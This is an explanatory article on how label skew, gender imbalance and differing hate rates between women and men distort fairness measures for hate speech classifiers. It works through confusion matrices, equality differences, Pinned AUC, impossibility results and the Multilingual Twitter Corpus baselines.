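# Label skew and gender imbalance in fairness tests of hate speech classifiers

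## Author gender, hate labels and two kinds of imbalance

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels short texts, usually social media posts, as hateful or not hateful. Platforms use classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how much hate circulates and whom it targets. A fairness test checks whether a classifier makes more mistakes for some people than for others. One common version compares its mistakes on posts written by women and by men.

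The result of that comparison depends on both the classifier and the posts used to test it. Hateful posts are usually a minority in a test set, sometimes a tiny one, and this uneven split between the two labels is called label skew. Many test sets also contain more posts by men than by women, or the reverse, which is called gender imbalance. Depending on the fairness measure and how the two imbalances combine, they can make a fair classifier look unfair or hide real unfairness.

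### How testers count a classifier's errors

Testing a hate speech classifier requires a set of posts that human annotators have labelled as hateful or not. Testers treat these labels as the truth, although annotators often disagree about what counts as hate. The classifier gets the same posts without the labels. Older classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, called training data. Today many users instead describe hate speech to a large language model and ask it to classify each post.

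In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of the newer models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a public suite of 3,728 short English test cases. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases left alone. Current classifiers therefore make few errors on short, fairly clear-cut sentences, but the average does not show whose posts the remaining errors affect.

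Setting the labels against the classifier's output gives four counts, and the table that holds them is a confusion matrix. Here is one for an invented test set of 1,000 posts, of which annotators labelled 300 hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hateful | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Labelled not hateful | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

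- False positive rate (FPR), the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags: 70/700 = 10%.
- False negative rate (FNR), the share of hateful posts that it misses: 60/300 = 20%.
- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful: 240/310 = 77%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of hateful posts caught (here 80%): 2 × 240 / (2 × 240 + 70 + 60) = 79%.
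- Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier sorts correctly: (240 + 630)/1,000 = 87%.
- Flag rate, the share of all posts that it flags: 310/1,000 = 31%.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, group such measures by what each one takes as given. FPR and FNR are error rates among posts with a given label, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are labelled hateful. In the table above, FPR and FNR are therefore each computed from a single row, whereas precision, F1, accuracy and flag rate use both rows and so depend on how many posts each row holds.

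The effect is easiest to see in accuracy. The textbook's example is a program that predicts, for every individual, no death in traffic next year. It is nearly always right, but useless. Hate speech is rare enough to cause the same problem. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), puts harmful content at no more than 3% of tweets, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be at least 97% accurate on a random sample of Twitter, with an FNR of 100%.

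Most classifiers compute a score for each post and flag posts that score above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR, so a comparison between groups at one threshold may come out differently at another.

A group fairness test fills in one confusion matrix per group and compares the ratios. *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification* (Huang, 2022) gives the working definition behind most such tests, which is that a classifier is biased if it performs better for the documents of some groups than for those of others. The definition doesn't specify which measure of performance to use, and much depends on that choice.

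Suppose that women wrote half of the 700 non-hateful posts in the invented test set, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 49 of theirs and 21 of the men's. The FPR is then 49/350 = 14% for women and 21/350 = 6% for men. The measured gap, meaning the difference between groups that a fairness measure shows on a given test set, is 8 percentage points. Many papers report it in the form of an equality difference, a measure that Lucas Dixon and colleagues introduced in 2018. For false positives it is

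FPED = |FPR(women) − FPR| + |FPR(men) − FPR|,

where FPR without a bracket is the rate for all posts together. Here that gives |14 − 10| + |6 − 10| = 8 points. The false negative version, FNED, has the same form. When the two groups make up the whole test set, the overall rate always lies between the two group rates, so the sum equals the plain gap between women and men. What it loses is the direction: an FPED of 8 points is the same number whether the classifier is harsher on women or on men.

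The two kinds of error also hurt different people. A false positive hurts the author, whose harmless post is removed, while a false negative mostly hurts whoever the post attacks. A higher FNR on men's posts would mean that a larger share of men's hateful posts stays up, and the victims could be of any gender.

### Three things called gender bias

A fairness test for hate speech classifiers can consider the gender of a post's author, of the people the post attacks, or of the people it mentions without attacking. If a woman posts that all men are scum, the author is female and the people attacked are male. If a man posts that his sister has just finished her degree, the author is male and the post mentions a woman but attacks nobody. Papers use "gender bias" for unequal treatment based on any of these, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

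Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, made a similar distinction for language in general, separating the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses, and the person speaking. The victim of a hateful post may be its topic or its addressee, so the two schemes do not match one to one, but both treat the author separately. Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters, because wording that reveals the speaker's gender is a poor guide to the gender of the person spoken about. A model trained to guess the speaker's gender averaged 78% accuracy on speakers but only 47% on the people spoken about.

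The evidence on the gender of the person attacked is recent. HateCheck contains 421 sentence templates that each have seven versions, identical except that they name women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates and compared how often a model missed the version about one group with how often it missed the other six. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. When the model with the larger gap explained these misses, it tended to describe the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, though it labelled the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. This pattern appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed the version about women. Giving the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which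 lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

In the same experiment, some groups at first seemed to suffer more false positives than others, but most of that difference vanished when Wang and Song compared only identical sentences. It came largely from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use about themselves. HateCheck includes these for only some groups, so the first comparison used different test items for different groups, and this looked like different treatment.

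Research on bias by the gender of the people mentioned in a text is older than research on bias by the gender of its author. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, gave the example of a classifier that marked "You are a good woman" as sexist, probably because "woman" occurred so often in the sexist tweets in its training data. They measured the problem with 576 pairs of made-up sentences that differed only in a gender word, using the equality differences defined above (FPED and FNED). For classifiers trained on a collection of 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, the differences ran from about 0.13 to 0.37, where 0 would mean equal error rates. For classifiers trained on a larger collection of abusive tweets, they stayed below 0.05. Those models are long obsolete, but later papers apply the same measures to author gender, so the results are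 easy to confuse. In this experiment, "female" means that the sentence contains a word such as "she" or "woman", and author gender is not tested.

A single classifier can treat both the people attacked and the people mentioned unequally. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found that popular detectors were better at spotting hate against some groups than others, and that they gave a text a higher hatefulness score merely because it mentioned certain identities. The second fault can partly mask the first. If the word "women" raises the score of every text containing it, the classifier will catch more attacks on women but also flag more harmless posts about them.

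Author gender is the gender that a dataset records or infers for the person who wrote a post. The literature does not always distinguish it from the gender of the post's target. In their survey's one short passage on evaluating gender bias, Garg and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeerak Waseem in which a classifier improved when it received the author's gender as an extra input. They attribute this gain to abusive words for women, which are more frequent in toxic posts, but those words concern the target. The author's gender can add information to the text only if women and men in the dataset differ in how often their posts count as hateful, or in what they mean by similar wording.

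A classifier that receives only the text can still treat women and men differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that hiding a sensitive attribute, here gender, seldom removes it, because many features that each correlate slightly with the attribute can together predict it well. In text, these features include vocabulary, topic and style. If women in the training data discuss certain subjects more than men do, a classifier that has learned to associate those subjects with hate speech will flag women more often.

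This makes author gender harder to test than the other two. A tester can replace "women" with "immigrants" in a sentence and keep everything else fixed, but cannot obtain the post that a particular woman would have written had she been a man. With some systems, a tester can attach a man's name to her post, but that only tests how the system reacts to a stated gender. The tests therefore use real posts by women and men, which differ in subject and wording and may also differ in the share that annotators labelled hateful.

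### Label skew, group label gap and gender imbalance

Label skew can describe a whole dataset or one group's posts within it, and the two may differ greatly. A group's hate rate, or base rate, is the share of its posts labelled hateful. The group label gap is the difference between two groups' hate rates. Gender imbalance is a difference in the number of posts or authors of each gender, regardless of how the posts are labelled.

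Overall figures do not determine the group label gap. Take the invented test set again, with 1,000 posts, half of them by women and 30% of them hateful. The 300 hateful posts could divide evenly between the genders, or 50 could come from women and 250 from men:

| Division of the hateful posts | Author gender | Hateful | Not hateful | Hate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Women | 150 | 350 | 30% |
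| Even | Men | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Uneven | Women | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Uneven | Men | 250 | 250 | 50% |

A paper that reported only "50% female, 30% hateful" would describe both datasets correctly, even though their labels are distributed differently. In the uneven dataset, the group label gap is 40 points. The women's posts are far more skewed than the dataset as a whole, and the men's posts have no label skew. The women's FNR is calculated from 50 hateful posts, compared with 150 in the even dataset.

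The missing information is the joint table, the count of posts for each combination of author gender and label. With two genders and two labels it has four numbers. The size of the dataset, the female share and the overall hate rate fix three of these degrees of freedom and leave one open. If f is the share of posts by women, the overall hate rate h is a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

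h = f × h(women) + (1 − f) × h(men).

One equation cannot determine both women's and men's hate rates. If f = 0.5 and h = 0.3, women's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, with men's rate falling from 60% to 0% as women's rises.

Gender imbalance is independent of how the hate labels are distributed. A dataset with 200 posts by women and 800 by men has a strong gender imbalance, but if the hate rate is 30% in both groups, it has no group label gap. The uneven dataset above has a group label gap but no gender imbalance.

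Counting posts can give a different gender balance from counting authors. If 100 women and 100 men contribute to a dataset but each man writes four times as many posts as each woman, the authors are balanced but only a fifth of the posts come from women. A few authors can also write most of the posts with a given label. In a widely used collection of tweets by Waseem and Dirk Hovy, according to Garg and colleagues, two authors wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote about 99% of the racist ones. If a collection like that were split by author gender, the hate rate for men or for women would mostly reflect the habits of two or three people. Garg and colleagues also question whether a classifier trained on it learns to recognise hate or the style of those few writers.

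A hate rate in a dataset also does not estimate how often women or men post hate. Hateful posts are so scarce in a random sample that dataset builders search for them. Some search for slurs and for topics that attract abuse. Others start from a random sample and then collect more posts that share keywords or user names with the toxic ones they found. Each method raises the overall hate rate well above the natural level, and there is no reason to expect the increase to be equal for both genders. A search for misogynist slurs may well turn up a different mix of authors than a search for ethnic slurs. A dataset's group label gap can therefore come from how its makers searched as well as from how people write.

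Both imbalances can occur in the training data, where they affect what the classifier learns, in the test data, where they affect only what the testers measure, or in both. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Huang, for instance, used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, so all three parts have the same joint table, apart from chance differences. If a large gap then appears on the test part, the composition of the data could have produced it by changing what the classifier learned or by changing what was measured, and the test result alone is not enough to determine which. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by training on ordinary tweets and testing on sentences whose composition they controlled, which they could do because they were studying words rather than authors.

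### The Multilingual Twitter Corpus

Few public hate speech datasets record anything about the people who wrote the posts. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) presents one that does, the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, which was published for this kind of fairness test. It covers English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The team combined existing datasets that other researchers had annotated, and added each author's age, country, race or ethnicity, and gender. They inferred these attributes from Twitter profiles, using the profile photo for gender. Crowd workers on the platform Figure Eight then checked the inferred attributes. Gender has two values in the corpus, female and male.

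The table's first two columns of figures give the overall shares for each language. The last two are calculated from these shares and do not come from the paper. They give the highest hate rate each group could have, assuming both published shares describe the same set of posts.

| Language | Hate rate | Female share | Highest possible hate rate, women | Highest possible hate rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
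| English | .370 | .499 | 74% | 74% |
| Italian | .195 | .307 | 64% | 28% |
| Polish | .089 | .324 | 27% | 13% |
| Portuguese | .205 | .569 | 36% | 48% |
| Spanish | .397 | .463 | 86% | 74% |

The lowest possible rate is zero in every case. For Italian, the published shares are compatible with a dataset in which nearly two thirds of the women's posts and none of the men's are hateful, or one in which women wrote no hateful posts. Neither extreme is plausible, but the shares do not rule out a gap of 20 points between women's and men's hate rates in either direction, and for Spanish or English they allow much larger gaps. The 2022 paper by Huang, which reuses four of the five languages, also lists the female share and the hate rate without the joint table of gender and label.

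Label skew varies widely between the languages. Fewer than one in eleven Polish posts is hateful, compared with about two in five Spanish posts. All of these rates are above 3%, the upper limit Garg and colleagues give for Twitter as a whole, as expected in datasets whose makers searched for hate. Different teams built the datasets in the corpus, so the contrast between Polish and Spanish probably reflects how those teams searched and what they counted as hateful more than differences between Polish and Spanish speakers. Gender imbalance is mild in English, Spanish and Portuguese but strong in Italian and Polish, where women wrote less than a third of the posts.

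Huang and colleagues trained four standard text classifiers of the time on the corpus as baselines and computed equality differences for each author attribute. They found high gender bias scores in Italian and Polish, and noted that these are the languages in which author gender is skewed.

The figures in the table are not enough to conclude that having too few women in the data makes the classifier treat women worse. Italian and Polish have the lowest female shares of the five languages, but they also have the lowest hate rates, so the effects of gender imbalance and label skew are hard to tell apart. Portuguese could help to separate them, since its hate rate is almost the same as the Italian one and women wrote more than half of its posts, but a single language is weak evidence.

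In later scores on the same corpus, the ranking of languages depended on the classifier. Huang reported the sum of FPED and FNED, in percentage points, for several classifiers in every language except Polish. With BERT, a language model from 2018, the sum was 4.9 for English, 12.9 for Italian, 15.6 for Spanish and 19.9 for Portuguese. Italian, the most gender-imbalanced of the four, scored lower than Spanish and Portuguese, which are both close to balance. With logistic regression, a much simpler method, Portuguese had the lowest score of the three smaller datasets and Spanish the highest. Only English, which has by far the most posts, kept its rank, with the lowest score each time.

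An equality difference compares error rates, and a group's error rate does not rise merely because the group is small. If women wrote a third of the posts and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts in each group, the FPED is zero, just as it would be with equal numbers. Gender imbalance can therefore produce a high score only indirectly. The classifier may have had too few posts by women to learn from, in which case it really does perform worse on their posts. Or the test set may contain so few hateful posts by women that a few errors change their FNR by many points, and the score could then be high even for a classifier that treats both genders alike. A high score could also come from a group label gap that the overall shares conceal, or from mistakes in the inferred genders. Only the first of these causes would clearly call for a different classifier.

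## Which fairness measures change when hate rates differ between women and men

In this invented example, a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 10% of non-hateful ones, regardless of the author's gender. The test set holds 1,000 posts by women, 20% of them hateful, and 1,000 by men, 40% of them hateful, so it has no gender imbalance but a group label gap of 20 percentage points. The example assumes that the classifier matches its error rates exactly on this test set.

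| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Hateful and missed | 40 | 80 |
| Not hateful but flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Not hateful and left alone | 720 | 540 |

These counts give the following values:

| Measure | Women | Men | Measured gap, in points | Who seems worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | .10 | .10 | 0 | Neither |
| FNR | .20 | .20 | 0 | Neither |
| Balanced accuracy | .85 | .85 | 0 | Neither |
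| Precision | .67 | .84 | 17.5 | Women |
| F1 | .73 | .82 | 9.3 | Women |
| Flag rate | .24 | .38 | 14 | Men |
| Accuracy | .88 | .86 | 2 | Men |

Only the measures that combine hateful and non-hateful posts show a gap between women and men, and which group looks worse off depends on the measure. A third of the women's flagged posts are not hateful, against about a sixth of the men's, so a tester who looked only at precision would conclude that the classifier is unfair to women. Accuracy, however, is slightly lower for men, because the classifier errs more often on hateful posts (20%) than on non-hateful ones (10%), and a larger share of the men's posts is hateful. If the two error rates were swapped, accuracy would be lower for women.

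*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) derives the flag-rate gap for any classifier with equal error rates in both groups. The gap is the difference between the groups' hate rates multiplied by the difference between recall and FPR, here 20 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14 points. It therefore grows as the classifier improves. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag 20% of women's posts and 40% of men's, a gap of 20 points.

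Label skew alone would not produce any of these gaps. If 20% of the men's posts were also hateful, all seven measures would match. Gender imbalance alone would not produce them either, because cutting the women's posts to 100, with 20 hateful, would leave every ratio in their column unchanged.

Measures that change with the hate rate are common. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) looked at 21 studies from 2023 and early 2024 that measured the fairness of a machine learning model in any field. Ten studies compared flag rates, three compared precision, two accuracy and one F1. Eleven compared recall, more than any other measure, and eight compared both error rates.

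### Equal precision or equal error rates

The precision gap in the example follows from an identity that ties a group's hate rate to its precision and both its error rates. Suppose a group has n posts and a hate rate of h. The classifier catches h × n × (1 − FNR) hateful posts. For each of these it also flags (1 − precision)/precision harmless ones, by the definition of precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − h) × n non-hateful posts gives the FPR. The n cancels:

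FPR = [h/(1 − h)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR).

For the women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for the men it is 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.8 = 0.10.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score of a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that it had equal precision, meaning that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and FNR, these base rates alone would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.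 Black defendants' FNR was in fact lower, which raises the ratio further.

The same thing can happen to a hate speech classifier. Suppose its developers adjust it until precision and recall are both 0.8 for each gender on the same 2,000 posts. F1 is then also 0.8 for each, and a report based on these three measures would show no gap. But the identity gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for women and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.13 for men. The classifier flags 40 of the women's 800 harmless posts and 80 of the men's 600, so a man's harmless post is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as a woman's.

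Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between two groups, a classifier with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The one exception is a classifier that never flags a harmless post, because its false positive rate is zero whatever the hate rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that output a probability. They considered three conditions:

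- Calibration within groups: of the posts by women that score 0.7, 70% are hateful, and likewise for men and for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: hateful posts have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: non-hateful posts have the same average score in both groups.

Three fairness conditions can all hold only if women and men have equal hate rates or the classifier predicts perfectly: calibration within each group, equal average scores for hateful posts, and equal average scores for non-hateful posts. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its hate rate h. If hateful posts average x and non-hateful posts average y in both groups, then h = h × x + (1 − h) × y, which rearranges to h/(1 − h) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for women and men, so h must be too, unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.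 Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal hate rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Some pairs of measures can still be equal across women and men, but only under certain conditions. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo show that flag rates and precision can both be equal if recall in the two groups is inversely proportional to their hate rates. If 20% of women's posts and 40% of men's posts are hateful, the classifier would have to catch twice as large a share of women's hateful posts as of men's. Flag rates and error rates can both be equal only if recall equals the false positive rate, which means that the classifier flags hateful and harmless posts at the same rate.

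When the share of posts labeled hateful differs between women and men, a fairness test will find a gap in some measure for almost any classifier. A gap in precision does not show that women's harmless posts are more likely than men's to be wrongly flagged. False positive and false negative rates stay equal despite the difference in labels if the classifier treats women's and men's hateful posts alike and their harmless posts alike. Whether equal error rates are the right standard is a separate question, and partly a moral one.

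### How group size enters the equality difference

FPED and FNED are computed from error rates, so they are also zero in the worked example. With only two groups, each equals the absolute difference between the error rates for women and men, even though the larger group has more weight in the overall rate.

Let w be the share of the non-hateful posts that women wrote. The overall FPR is the weighted average

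FPR = w × FPR(women) + (1 − w) × FPR(men).

Subtracting this from each group's rate gives

FPR(women) − FPR = (1 − w) × [FPR(women) − FPR(men)],

FPR(men) − FPR = −w × [FPR(women) − FPR(men)].

FPED adds the absolute values of these two differences. The weights (1 − w) and w sum to 1, so FPED = |FPR(women) − FPR(men)| for any w. The same steps work for FNED, with w as the share of hateful posts that women wrote. With the earlier rates of 14% and 6%, FPED stays at 8 points whether women wrote half of the harmless posts or a twentieth, although chance can distort the measured rates of a very small group. The highest score that Park and colleagues found, about 0.37, was a gap of about 37 points.

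The proof requires that the overall rate cover only women and men. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 non-hateful posts, 300 by women, 300 by men and 400 by authors of unknown gender. The FPR is 10% for women, 10% for men and 20% for the rest, so the overall FPR is 14%. If a tester uses that overall rate but sums only over women and men, FPED is 4 + 4 = 8 percentage points, even though women and men have the same FPR.

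With three or more groups, FPED depends on their relative sizes even when the groups together cover all the posts. If three groups have FPRs of 10%, 10% and 20%, FPED is 13.3 percentage points when each has the same number of harmless posts, 11 points when the last group has a tenth of them, and 18 points when it has four fifths. The largest difference in FPR between any two groups is 10 points in all three cases.

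Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and pointed out that FPED and FNED also tend to grow as testers add groups, because they are plain sums. Suppose a tester splits the women and men, with FPRs of 14% and 6%, into younger and older authors, and age makes no difference. Each of the four groups is 4 points from the overall rate of 10%, so FPED doubles from 8 to 16 points. Dividing by the number of groups removes the doubling, but the two-group score is then 4 points, half the actual gap. Scores divided this way can't be compared with scores that aren't. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting the result for every group, which also shows which group has the higher error rate, information that an equality difference hides.

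Per-group results can mislead if each one is given as a distance from the overall rate. Suppose women wrote only 10% of the harmless posts, and the FPR is 14% for women and 6% for men. The overall FPR is then 6.8%, which is 7.2 points from the women's rate but only 0.8 from the men's. Women look like the exception because men wrote most of the harmless posts. A group label gap has a similar effect. In the worked example, women wrote half of all posts, but 57% of the harmless ones and a third of the hateful ones, so the overall FPR would be closer to the women's rate and the overall FNR closer to the men's. Comparing women with men directly, or giving both rates, avoids these problems.

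### Pinned AUC

Testers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to avoid depending on one threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Each comparison uses one post of each label, so the AUC does not depend on how common hate is.

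An AUC computed only on women's posts can miss bias that raises all their scores equally. If a classifier added 0.3 to the score of every post by a woman, the ranking of women's posts would stay the same, and so would their AUC. But at a shared threshold, the classifier would flag a larger share of women's harmless posts than of men's.

Dixon and colleagues proposed Pinned AUC in 2018, alongside the equality differences, to detect shifts in a group's scores. The tester takes a group's posts, adds an equally large random sample from the whole dataset, and computes the AUC of the combined set. If the group's harmless posts score too high, they outrank some hateful posts from the general sample, and the AUC falls.

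A year later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that Pinned AUC, the team's own measure, is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. Each compares non-hateful posts from either the group or the general sample with hateful posts from either one. Its weight is its share of all possible pairs of a non-hateful and a hateful post. If half the posts in both sources are hateful, each weight is a quarter. If the group's hate rate changes, the weights and Pinned AUC change too, even if the four AUCs stay the same.

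Borkan and colleagues demonstrated this with the first version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. The test set had 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, and half of the sentences for each term were toxic. The word "gay" occurred in 1,514 sentences. Borkan and colleagues deleted a random half of the non-toxic ones, which left 1,136, about two thirds of them toxic. They repeated the deletion 100 times and averaged the results. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the classifier looked less biased although it had not changed. A later version, retrained to reduce bias, scored 0.96 on the intact test set, so deleting non-toxic sentences raised the original classifier's score by almost half as much as retraining did.

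The component AUCs explain the rise. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives three of the four for the same word and classifier. We assume the fourth, for the general sample alone, is 0.95, and calculate the weights from the numbers of sentences.

| Non-toxic sentences from | Toxic sentences from | AUC | Weight before deletion | Weight after |
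|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | General sample | .95 (assumed) | 25% | 26% |
| "Gay" | "Gay" | .98 | 25% | 23% |
| General sample | "Gay" | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |
| "Gay" | General sample | .57 | 25% | 17% |

The weighted averages are 0.875 and 0.909, close to the published 0.87 and 0.91. The classifier wrongly scored harmless sentences with "gay" about as high as toxic sentences without it, and the AUC for that comparison was 0.57. Deleting half of those harmless sentences cut the comparison's weight in the average from 25% to 17%.

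This experiment concerned words in the text, but the decomposition works equally well for author gender. If a classifier scores women's and men's hateful posts alike, and their harmless posts alike, all four AUCs are equal and changing their weights cannot create a gap in Pinned AUC. A difference in hate rates between women and men makes Pinned AUC exaggerate or hide an existing bias, whereas it makes precision differ even when error rates are equal.

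The replacement that Borkan and colleagues propose is to report the components separately, with two further measures:

- Subgroup AUC uses only the group's own posts.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares the group's harmless posts with hateful posts from the rest of the data. A low value means that many thresholds would produce extra false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares the group's hateful posts with harmless posts from the rest, and a low value points to extra false negatives.
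- The positive and negative Average Equality Gaps compare posts with the same label. The positive one is ½ minus the probability that a random hateful post from the rest outscores a random hateful post from the group, and the negative one does the same for harmless posts. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither side tends to score higher.

None of these five measures depends on the hate rate, because each compares the same two cells of the joint table. In a simulation, Borkan and colleagues shifted a group's scores upwards, then repeated the test with far more toxic than non-toxic posts in the group. BPSN AUC was 0.76 both times, and both Average Equality Gaps stayed at 0.5. However, the measures do not detect every difference between groups. All five looked normal when a group's simulated scores were more spread out than the rest but had the same average and no overlap between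 labels. The measures also need a score for every post, which a language model asked only for a label does not provide.

Real data has the imbalance that Pinned AUC cannot handle. In the 1.8 million online comments that Borkan and colleagues released for such tests, raters found 8% toxic overall, but 14% of those that mention women, 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay people. When comments are instead grouped by author gender, with only two groups, the "rest" for women is men, so the BPSN AUC for women is the same as the BNSP AUC for men. The six AUCs, three for each gender, therefore reduce to four different numbers.

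### What happens when only the hate rate changes

Because dataset makers search for hate, hate rates usually differ between the dataset and the platform where the classifier will run. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analysed this kind of change in general, calling it group-conditional prior shift. The share of positive cases changes by a different amount in each group, but the features of each group's positive and negative cases stay the same. For example, the share of women's posts that are hateful could rise or fall, but their hateful posts would still be the same sort of posts.

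Under this assumption recall, FPR, FNR and each group's own AUC stay fixed at every threshold. A classifier with equal error rates in one dataset has equal error rates in the other. The flag rate moves along a straight line,

flag rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × FPR,

and precision along a curve,

precision = h × recall / [h × recall + (1 − h) × FPR].

For the classifier in the worked example, with a recall of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, the formulas give these values:

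| Hate rate | Flag rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | .12 | .20 | .32 | .90 |
| 5% | .14 | .30 | .43 | .90 |
| 10% | .17 | .47 | .59 | .89 |
| 20% | .24 | .67 | .73 | .88 |
| 40% | .38 | .84 | .82 | .86 |

Precision changes fastest with the hate rate when hate is rare. Hate rates of 5% for women and 10% for men produce a precision gap of 17 points, the same as rates of 20% and 40%, although the first pair differs by only 5 points and the second by 20. In a heavily skewed dataset, a difference of a few points in hate rates can therefore produce a large precision gap. Label skew causes no gap by itself, but it affects how large a gap a given difference in hate rates will cause.

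Asiaee and Aryan also proved that equal flag rates rarely persist after such a shift. If a classifier flags women and men equally often at one pair of hate rates, it will do so at another pair only if it is uninformative (recall equal to FPR) or if the two hate rates change in one exact proportion. In their simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 for every size of shift, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. Giving each group its own threshold made the flag rates equal again but raised the error-rate gap from 0.03 to about 0.15, the trade-off that the impossibility results predict.

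Error rates are only this stable if the kind of hate stays the same as its amount changes, and keyword searches can easily change the kind of hate in a dataset. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts that contain a slur and 50% of those without one, for both genders. If three quarters of the women's hateful posts contain slurs but only half of the men's do, recall is 80% for women and 70% for men. Collecting posts by searching for slurs could create such a difference, and equal hate rates would not remove it.

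In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) concluded that comparisons of recall and of precision are more sensitive to label skew than comparisons of accuracy, which seems to contradict the finding that error rates are the stable measures. They listed every possible pair of confusion matrices for two groups with 56 cases in total, more than 553 million combinations, treated all of them as equally likely, and examined how each measure's values were distributed. With only two positive cases, one in each group, recall in a group can only be 0 or 1, so the recall gap takes very few values and is often exactly zero, while accuracy can still take many values.

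That result describes how finely a measure can register differences across all possible classifiers, and it is a good reason to distrust an FNR based on a few hateful posts. It does not show how one classifier's measured gap changes when hate rates differ. Their experiment on census data, which predicted high incomes and compared women with men, does not show this either, because they varied the overall share of high earners but kept it the same for both genders.

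### A small gap from a classifier that does not work

A measure that is unaffected by different hate rates can still give a misleadingly good result. A program that ignored the text and flagged 30% of posts at random would have an FPR of 30% and a recall of 30% for both women and men, so FPED, FNED and the flag-rate gap would all be zero. Of the measures in the worked table, precision, F1 and accuracy would differ between genders, and precision would equal each gender's hate rate.

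Something close to this happened in the baselines that Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) published with the Multilingual Twitter Corpus. They trained logistic regression, two older kinds of neural network (a CNN and an RNN) and BERT on each language. The table shows BERT's AUC and its summed equality differences for author gender, beside the range of the other three classifiers:

| Language | AUC, BERT | AUC, others | FPED + FNED, BERT | FPED + FNED, others |
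|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .58 | .92–.94 | .016 | .068–.079 |
| Italian | .50 | .73–.76 | .097 | .158–.165 |
| Polish | .47 | .80–.82 | .055 | .309–.459 |
| Portuguese | .52 | .63–.72 | .180 | .031–.182 |
| Spanish | .51 | .71–.76 | .037 | .069–.292 |

BERT had the lowest gender bias score in four of the five languages, but in all five it could barely tell hateful posts from harmless ones. Some of the published Spanish totals do not match the sum of their parts, but BERT scores lowest in Spanish with either the published or the recalculated totals. The accuracy figures partly hid how poorly BERT detected hate speech. It was 82% accurate in Polish, where a program that flagged nothing would have been about 91% accurate.

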